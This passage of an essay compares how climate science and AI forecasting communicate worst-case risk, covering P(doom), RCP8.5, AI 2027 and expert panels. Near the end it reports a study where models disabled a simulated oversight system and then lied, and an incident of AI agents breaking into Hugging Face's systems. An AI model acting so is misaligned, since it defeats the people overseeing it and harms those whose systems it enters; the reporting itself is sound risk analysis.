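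They also argued, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people can do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's private estimate is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred low-regret policies, like the city's insulation, that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

The argument about evidence has held up fairly well. AI has advanced greatly since 2024, so we know more about how soon systems might be dangerous, but we still have neither a measured frequency of catastrophe nor an accepted theory of it. The policy advice is more open to dispute. Better security at AI companies may be a low-regret option, worthwhile at almost any probability of catastrophe. But such options don't help us decide whether to halt development for a long time, which would be very expensive if the danger were negligible and could be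 essential if it were large.

Some forecasters have since come to partly agree with the critics. Lohn reports that the researchers who compared sceptical and concerned forecasters now think alternatives to ordinary probability deserve more weight.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's 2026 proposal, one such alternative, uses evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that allows some weight to remain unassigned. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), and writes the result as [C, N, I]. Belief is C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 − N, whatever the evidence against a catastrophe does not rule out, and it exceeds belief by I.

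To obtain a probability, Lohn ignores I and calculates C / (C + N). The last column of the table shows another common conversion, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn's rule | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
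| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The first two rows show the earlier pair of experts who both say 25%, one with strong evidence on each side and one with almost none. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may mean the third triplet, with some evidence for a catastrophe and none against. Lohn's rule turns that triplet into a probability of 100%, which few of them would accept, so the rule seems unreliable when the evidence is one-sided.

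The triplets could also explain the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned forecaster with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25%. They would have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it was. However, nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

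Combining experts' judgements is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined Belief of 32% if the rest of their weight is ignorance, but 4% if the rest is evidence against. The rule can also produce absurd results when experts conflict. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes as an important shortcoming.

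Readers may also misunderstand the new terms. Any event with little evidence against it has a Plausibility close to 100%, and a headline writer could easily turn "99.7% plausible" into "almost certain". This would be the opposite of the mistake that "low likelihood" encourages. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, which is a reason to test how people interpret the figures before governments adopt them.

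### Why a decision still implies a probability

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, can reply to both Lohn and the critics of P(doom) that any decision about a safeguard implies a judgement about the probability. Suppose an AI safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. The second expert's Belief is 0.1% and their Plausibility is 99.7%, so the threshold lies between them. A government that follows Belief will reject the safeguard, acting as if the probability were below 5%, while one that follows Plausibility will adopt it, acting as if the probability were above 5%.

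An argument from the 1920s and 1930s supports this. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be drawn into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone with a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility can avoid this loss by refusing bets at odds inside the gap. A government can't refuse to bet, because leaving AI unregulated is also a bet.

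Bayesians can also represent ignorance. An estimate of 25% might reflect evidence equivalent to one event in four trials, or to 250 in 1,000. If one more trial produced an event, the first estimate would rise to 40% and the second would barely change. An expert could therefore report a probability and say how much particular evidence would change it, without adopting Lohn's mathematics.

This reply shows that a decision-maker can't avoid acting as if some probability were true, but not that experts know the probability or that a government can justify a costly law by citing one. A regulator could partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection by publishing the break-even probability for each measure, along with the evidence that the risk is above or below it. People who distrust every estimate of P(doom) could still check the costs and see how high the risk would have to be to justify the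 measure.

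## The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5: a worst case read as a forecast

The probability of an Atlantic collapse depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which physics can't predict. Climate scientists therefore calculate what would happen under several scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. One of the most widely used, RCP8.5, describes a future in which the world burns far more coal than it does today. Many readers, including many scientists, mistook it for a forecast.

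### What RCP8.5 was for

Climate modellers needed new emissions scenarios for AR5, but they could use only a few because each run of a large model takes a lot of computing time. Researchers chose four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) to span the range of scenarios in the published literature. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre, so RCP2.6 was the mildest and RCP8.5 the most extreme.

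*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) sets out the assumptions behind the highest-emissions pathway. World population reaches 12 billion by 2100, and incomes grow slowly. Energy efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, about half the historical rate. Renewable energy gets only modestly cheaper and conventional oil becomes scarce, so coal use rises almost tenfold, partly to make liquid fuel. No government adopts an explicit climate policy.

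An extreme scenario is useful to modellers because a large change in climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. This ranking is not a probability, and the developers of the RCPs did not assign a likelihood to any of the four scenarios.

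### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to show the effects of inaction. In 2010 the designers of the RCPs had warned against using it as the no-policy case for the other three, because each pathway made different assumptions about population and technology. They had planned to have a fuller set of scenarios, including several without climate policy, ready for AR5, but the set appeared in 2017, about five years late.

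The developers' wording also led people to read RCP8.5 as a forecast. Riahi and colleagues called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", by which they meant one of many business-as-usual cases, with high emissions. Riahi later told Hausfather that the phrase should have been clearer. After AR5, hundreds of papers called the scenario "business as usual", and news reports repeated the label.

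Estimates of the scenario's probability differ widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts, told to assume that governments adopt no climate policy, gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance. A study co-authored by Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that emissions would exceed the scenario's by 2100. Part of the gap may come from the survey's no-policy assumption.

### The dispute over the label

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper, so RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. Scientific American also reported a concern that unreasonable scenarios could make the goals of the Paris Agreement seem harder to achieve than they are.

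The climatologist Michael Mann objected to the correction in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt of NASA was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought doing so was "not very substantive".

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues made the strongest defence of RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's, according to their institute Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match for current and stated policies up to 2050, which is as far ahead as many planners need to look.

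The 1% match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because cumulative totals change slowly when emissions trends diverge. Suppose two worlds start with the same annual emissions, which then stay flat in one and grow by 1% a year in the other. After ten years their cumulative totals differ by only about 5%, but after 90 years the second world emits about 2.4 times as much per year as the first. Hausfather and Peters also replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, which had been higher than RCP8.5 assumed, while fossil-fuel emissions had been lower.

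In AR6, published in 2021, the IPCC largely agreed with the critics. *IPCC Report Relies on RCP 8.5*, by CEI, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation, quotes AR6's statement that the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios "is considered low". CEI complained that the IPCC kept using them anyway. It is consistent to study a future and consider it improbable, but readers need to see that judgement next to the results.

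### The new high end

The highest scenario for AR7 has much lower emissions than RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, state that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each of four IPCC cycles through the same simple climate model.

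| IPCC report | Highest scenario | Warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| AR5 | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| AR6 | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| AR7 | High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the "business as usual" category. Their Medium scenario keeps policies as they were in 2025, but they warn against treating it as the most likely future. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible" and decline to give probabilities because the judgements needed to assign them are not widely shared. They also note that the scenarios leave out any effect of climate damage on the economy, which matters most for the High scenario.

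Extreme warming is still possible, though it would probably come later. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster calculate that the High scenario roughly matches the old RCP8.5 warming by 2150. They also note that the IPCC now expects more harm from a given amount of warming than it used to, so a lower temperature range doesn't mean proportionally less damage.

### The chance given a scenario and the overall chance

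Every temperature in the table is conditional on people following a particular emissions path. An overall probability also requires a probability for each path. Hausfather gives about a 60% chance of warming above 4°C by 2150 under the High scenario and about 25% under Medium. The table combines these figures with two invented sets of probabilities for the paths, and treats the chance as zero if emissions fall to net zero this century.

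| Path | Chance of more than 4°C by 2150 | Weight if policy stalls | Weight if policy tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Lower emissions | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| **Overall chance** | | **18.5%** | **9.25%** |

The overall chance halves even though the climate responds to emissions in the same way. In both columns, about two thirds of the risk comes from the Medium path, which is less dangerous than High but more probable. People who look only at the worst scenario, or who think that retiring RCP8.5 has removed the risk, therefore miss most of it.

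The more useful figure depends on who needs it. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall can't affect global emissions, so it needs the overall chance. A large government choosing a climate policy needs the conditional chances, because its choice helps determine how likely each emissions scenario is. If its advisers give it only the overall figure, that figure already includes a guess about what the government will decide.

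The same applies to P(doom). One person may say 10% because they put the risk at 20% if companies keep racing and almost zero if governments intervene, and think the two equally likely. Another may put the risk at 10% whether or not governments intervene. They give the same number but disagree about whether it is worth asking a government to act. AI surveys could separate these views by specifying the policy in the question, as the ice-sheet survey specified the temperature.

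### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning can later look like a false alarm if people act on it and the disaster doesn't happen. President Trump treated RCP8.5 as a false alarm in May 2026, when he posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither created nor retired the scenario, and that a scenario is not a prediction. Chris Smith, one of the researchers behind the new scenarios, told them that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Andrew King, another researcher behind the new scenarios, also credited action on emissions in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026).

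Climate action explains only part of the difference between RCP8.5 and the warming now expected. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, about 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues attribute about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress, because an average no-policy scenario would have led to about 3.5°C. The remaining 1°C was never likely. Scientists who credit climate action with the whole difference are again treating RCP8.5 as the expected future, the mistake that gave Trump's attack some of its force. A White House order in May 2025 had already criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5, citing scientists' own warnings against presenting the scenario as likely.

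Researchers can sometimes check what a warning achieved. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate the world without that agreement, and in a 2009 simulation led by Paul Newman of NASA, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. It is less clear what warnings about the "millennium bug" achieved. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software before 2000, and little went wrong, even in countries that had prepared much less.

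AI resembles the second case more than the first. If nothing terrible happens in the next 20 years, nobody will have an agreed model for working out whether safety measures were the reason. People who issue warnings can reduce this problem by stating in advance what action they assume will be taken and what they would expect to see without it. A warning can also make the danger worse. For example, a government that reads about a coming race to build powerful AI may try to win it.

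### Climate Endgame

Hausfather and Peters objected to the prominence of an extreme scenario, but other researchers think science neglects the worst cases. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues asked whether climate change could cause society to collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct, and argued that scientists had dangerously underexplored the question. They pointed to evidence that IPCC reports discuss warming of 3°C and above less often than its probability would justify. They proposed studying how warming could cause mass deaths or combine with war and financial crisis, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

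Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that implausible scenarios such as RCP8.5 already dominated research on climate impacts, so extreme futures were not being neglected. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophe does not require RCP8.5, because climate sensitivity could be high, or several shocks at once could cause a society to fail even under moderate warming.

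Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by a worst case. A paper that calculates crop yields under RCP8.5 covers extreme emissions, but usually not how countries would respond to food shortages. Climate research can therefore focus too much on extreme emissions and too little on how badly countries might react to the effects. AI research could develop the same imbalance if it studied very capable systems in detail but not how institutions would respond to a serious accident.

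The exchange was also about publicity. Avit Bhowmik and colleagues worried that focusing on catastrophe could harm democratic climate action, and Kemp and colleagues replied that the two did not conflict.

### Twelve years

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C. In its scenarios that kept warming to that level with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions were about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. *The Guardian* reported this under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". A few months later the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said she had not meant this literally.

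The IPCC described what would have to happen by 2030 to meet a particular target. It did not say that a catastrophe would occur in 2030, or that 1.5°C was the threshold for one. Warming of 1.6°C is less harmful than 1.7°C, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after the 1.5°C target is missed. Myles Allen, one of the report's authors, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned the same year that a deadline could lead people to accept drastic emergency measures before it passed, or make them fatalistic afterwards.

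David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970 and found that 48 of the predicted dates had already passed. Opponents can easily cite each one as a failed prediction, even if the scientists whose work inspired it never gave a date.

A deadline makes more sense when the danger has a threshold. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, safeguards introduced a year later would be useless. But nobody knows when that might happen, so a campaigner who names a date still risks their credibility.

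### Whether alarming messages motivate people

Experiments on frightening climate messages have had mixed results. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley a news article about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. A second experiment, with 45 people, had a similar result. Both samples were small and the effect depended on the reader's beliefs, yet these studies are often cited as proof that fear backfires.

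Much larger bodies of evidence suggest that frightening messages usually have a modest effect in the intended direction. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly from studies of health messages. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and by more when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages reliably backfired. However, these results may not apply as well to climate change, because one person can do little about it, whereas a smoker can respond to a health warning by quitting.

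Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative climate communication experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant saw one of 11 interventions or none. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for planting real trees.

- The message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing by about 12%, the largest effect on that measure.
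- The best interventions for belief and policy support were different ones, and they raised those measures by only 2–3%.
- No intervention increased tree planting. Several reduced it, including the one that provoked negative emotions.

Alarm seems better at spreading a message than at getting people to act on it. Gentler interventions also reduced tree planting, so fear may not have been the cause. The results come from a single exposure, whereas people hear about climate change for years. Nobody has shown in a comparable experiment what happens to trust when a specific deadline passes.

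### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading American company in early 2027, then take over AI research, and far exceed human abilities by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control of the AI. In the other, the company races against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

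The introduction called the scenario the authors' "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. A note explained that 2027 was roughly their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long right tail, its most likely year comes before its median. A forecaster can therefore sincerely name 2027 as the most likely year while thinking the event will probably happen later.

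This distinction was easy to miss, much like the phrase "business as usual" in the paper on RCP8.5, because the year was in the title and its explanation was in a note. Many reports treated the scenario as a prediction that AI would reach this level in 2027, and some skipped to the ending in which humanity dies. The full scenario was much less probable than its main claim because it specified hundreds of details.

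The authors have since changed their dates several times. The milestones differ, so the rows below show the direction of change better than its exact size.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
| November 2025 | The same | Kokotajlo said "around 2030", with much uncertainty |
| End of 2025 | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 |
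| Early 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | All the update's authors thought 2027 likely |

The third and fourth rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. The group's November update shortened them much more. Before that update, even the author who expected this AI soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

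Critics saw the later dates given in November 2025 as a failure. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that people who call a forecast "AI 2027" and then move to 2030 should change the name. Kokotajlo replied that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, but that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. In January 2026 they published a correction of news reports about the delay, saying they had never been confident that such AI would arrive in 2027 (summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*).

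Other critics looked at the method. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" showed that one of the growth curves behind the dates reached superhuman ability within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. This is a more serious criticism than a missed date, because a bad model can give the right date by luck. The authors accepted some of titotal's points and revised their model.

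The damage to the authors' credibility seems limited so far. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The November forecast also made the earlier announcements of failure look premature. But readers can still judge the whole argument by the date in the title. If 2027 ends without such AI, many will conclude that the danger was imaginary, although a two-year delay would hardly affect the case for preparing.

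Publishing frequent updates with reasons is good practice, and it lets outsiders score the forecasts. But some audiences see only the changes and take them as a sign of unreliability. The scenario would have drawn somewhat less attention with no year in its title and a probability next to its first paragraph, but the updates would have been much easier to explain.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

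In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Critics objected that such warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. An editorial in *Nature* that June asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and rated their concern about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

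This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects in places where attention is limited. A legislature has a limited number of days for debate, and a foundation that funds research on human extinction can't spend the same money on studying discrimination. The experiments also measured concern soon after people read a few headlines, so they can't show whether the worry lasts or leads anyone to act.

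## Scientific panels: what consensus does to the worst case

Most people can't judge whether a warning about climate change or AI is sound, so it matters who issues it. A scientific panel usually carries more weight than a single researcher, because its members have checked each other's claims and agreed on the wording. But a panel that publishes only what everyone can accept may soften the worst case or leave it out. Critics have made this complaint about the IPCC for about 20 years. Two newer panels that assess AI have already had to decide what to write about catastrophe.

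### How the IPCC writes a summary

Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors. AR6's physical-science report had 198 authors, plus 36 review editors who checked that the authors dealt with reviewers' comments. The authors first met in mid-2018 and finished in August 2021.

Outside experts reviewed the first draft, experts and governments reviewed the second, and governments then commented on the final draft of the summary. The authors received about 78,000 comments in total and had to respond to each one.

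At the last stage, delegates and authors meet to go through the summary sentence by sentence, normally until no government maintains an objection. Delegates can change the wording of the summary's findings but not the underlying chapters, and the authors can reject any wording that contradicts those chapters.

### How a worst case gains or loses strength

Suppose three authors put the highest believable sea-level rise by 2100 at 0.8, 1.2 and 2 metres. If they report only what all three consider possible, their range stops at 0.8 metres. If they exclude only what all three consider impossible, it extends to 2 metres. Both ranges reflect a consensus, so the effect of seeking agreement depends on whether the authors have to agree on what to include or on what to exclude. AR6's combined sea-level range followed the second approach more closely than AR4's table, which left out faster ice flow.

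Review can strengthen or weaken a report's account of the worst case. A reviewer may point out a danger that the authors overlooked, and they then have to add it or explain why not. But a reviewer may also ask for more evidence. Extreme outcomes usually have fewer studies behind them, and softening a sentence takes less work than defending it.

Government approval affects the text before the meeting starts. *Uncertainty* reports that authors leave findings they consider too contentious to win approval in the chapters or the technical summary, which get less scrutiny. One author told the researcher Scott Janzwood that having to consider confidence levels for the summary was a "reality check". This selection may remove weak claims as well as uncomfortable ones, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

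Governments sometimes leave alarming material in. In 2021 they approved a headline statement that ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation could not be ruled out and belonged in risk assessment. When they approved the summary on cutting emissions in 2014, they deleted figures that grouped countries by income. Delegates may care more about who is blamed for emissions than about how frightening the projections are.

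### Delegates and the uncertainty rules

The approval meeting for AR6's physical-science summary took place online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegation objected first that parts of the text did not use the IPCC's calibrated language, and then to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence about human influence on the climate. India's delegate added that confidence in human influence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the meeting, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The compromise kept the claim unequivocal but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land".

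Another dispute concerned how much greenhouse gases had contributed to recent warming. The Saudi delegate wanted to call them the "main" driver rather than the "dominant" one, because "dominant" was not calibrated. The delegate also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". The second argument confuses two quantities. In the approved summary, "main driver" means that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming, and "very likely" is the probability that this is true.

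Germany's delegation pushed the other way, asking why the authors called it only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference.

None of these exchanges changed the science much. But *Uncertainty* describes the Saudi interventions as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on hard-to-quantify statements, which the delegation regularly asked the authors to delete. A rule of deleting whatever can't be quantified would most affect statements about outcomes such as a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, whose probability nobody knows.

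### The charge of excessive caution

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and two colleagues argued in *Science* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had become less useful. Governments by then mostly accepted that humans were warming the planet, and they now needed to understand the extreme possibilities, which a consensus may play down. Oppenheimer and colleagues also worried that policymakers would anchor on the agreed central numbers. Their main example was AR4's treatment of the ice sheets. They wanted the IPCC to describe its authors' disagreements more openly.

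James Hansen, who then led a NASA climate institute, blamed the habits of scientists more generally. He recalled that after the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, researchers who played down such dangers seemed to do better at getting funding. In a court case about car emissions, a lawyer asked Hansen to name one glaciologist who agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. Hansen could not on the spot, although several had expressed deep concern in private.

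Hansen's example had ice sheets raising the sea by 1 cm in the decade to 2015 and this amount doubling every decade, for a total of about 5 metres by 2095. The 1 cm was roughly right, but satellite measurements up to 2020 did not show the doubling. Scientists who declined to endorse the 5 metres may have been reticent, or they may simply have doubted that the amount would double every decade.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, gave the fullest version of the charge in 2013, arguing that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. As evidence, they cited Arctic sea ice, which had shrunk faster than most models projected, and sea level, which had risen faster than the IPCC's central projection. They also cited a study of American newspapers, in which new findings were more than 20 times as likely to show that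 climate change was worse than expected as that it was milder.

Newspapers prefer dramatic findings, so the last figure probably exaggerates the imbalance. The other examples are stronger evidence, but they don't establish the cause. A model that leaves out fast-moving ice will produce projections that are too low even if the scientists who built it have no fear of drama.

### Errors in the other direction

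The IPCC has also overstated dangers. In AR4, the volume on impacts gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The claim came from a campaign group's report, and it remained in the chapter after review. It never appeared in the summary for policymakers, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

Temperature projections show little sign of excessive caution. In 1990 the IPCC's best estimate was warming of about 0.3°C per decade under high emissions. The world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade over the next 30 years, partly because emissions were lower than in that scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. After they corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 were consistent with the warming that followed.

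So the charge is strongest for processes that models simulate badly, such as ice loss, and weak for average temperature. This matters for AI because no model behind an AI catastrophe estimate is as well tested as the climate models used for temperature.

### What agreement is worth

In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the usual defence of consensus, that people trust it, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change clearly raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but it raised their own belief and worry only slightly and had no measurable effect on their support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference.

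Another defence is that governments can't easily dispute findings they approved themselves. The record is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. But approval gave negotiators numbers that were hard to reject, and in 2021 nearly 200 governments put the main ones into the Glasgow Climate Pact: a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, compared with 2010, and net zero around the middle of the century.

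A panel can earn this influence without line-by-line approval. The scientists who assess the ozone layer for the Montreal Protocol write their own executive summary, and governments have repeatedly strengthened that treaty in response to their findings. But replacing a few industrial chemicals was easier than replacing fossil fuels, so the comparison favors the ozone panel.

### Two panels on AI

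World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers who commented on a draft. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed it. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations.

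The UN General Assembly created the other body in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members. The Assembly voted to appoint them for three years, despite US opposition. They serve in a personal capacity and cover only non-military AI. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report represents "a broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point.

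| | IPCC, AR6 physical science | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 198 authors chosen by the IPCC's bureau | More than 30 writers led by a chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who has the final say | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
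| Time taken | About three years | About one year | About three months |
| Defined terms for likelihood | Yes | None in the sections on future capabilities and loss of control | None |

The two AI panels are not fully independent of each other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the February report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly. Agreement between them about a danger is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that worked separately.

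### How they describe loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

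They conclude that loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is clearer than the IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact", because readers are unlikely to mistake "uncertain" for "small". But they describe the disagreement as one between "some experts" and "others", which could mean an even split or a few dissenters. The section on loss of control includes no survey results, although AI researchers have answered such surveys for years.

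Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In early 2026, however, they judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, such as working independently for long periods. They also listed what was missing from the research, including detailed accounts of how control might be lost and agreed thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous. The IPCC's 2010 guidance recommends something similar when authors can't give a probability.

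The July report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less precise. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and society's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and says we lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The summary does not define "catastrophic", and "may" covers any probability above zero. A closing section lists seven areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and biological weapons. The list omits loss of control, although the panel elsewhere calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem. The seven areas are only examples, so the omission may mean little.

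The co-chairs used stronger language than the panel had agreed on. In a press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, since a guarantee requires certainty. Ressa called the risks to "our species" too high. Readers of the news coverage may not notice which statements all 40 members supported.

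### A real incident

In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

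This seems to contradict the February assessment that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because the two documents define "loss of control" differently. The brief uses the term whenever people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system, so the loss need not be permanent or very hard to reverse. People did stop the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in the February report's sense. A reader who didn't check the definitions might conclude that the worst case had already begun.

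The panel does not predict the worst case, a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

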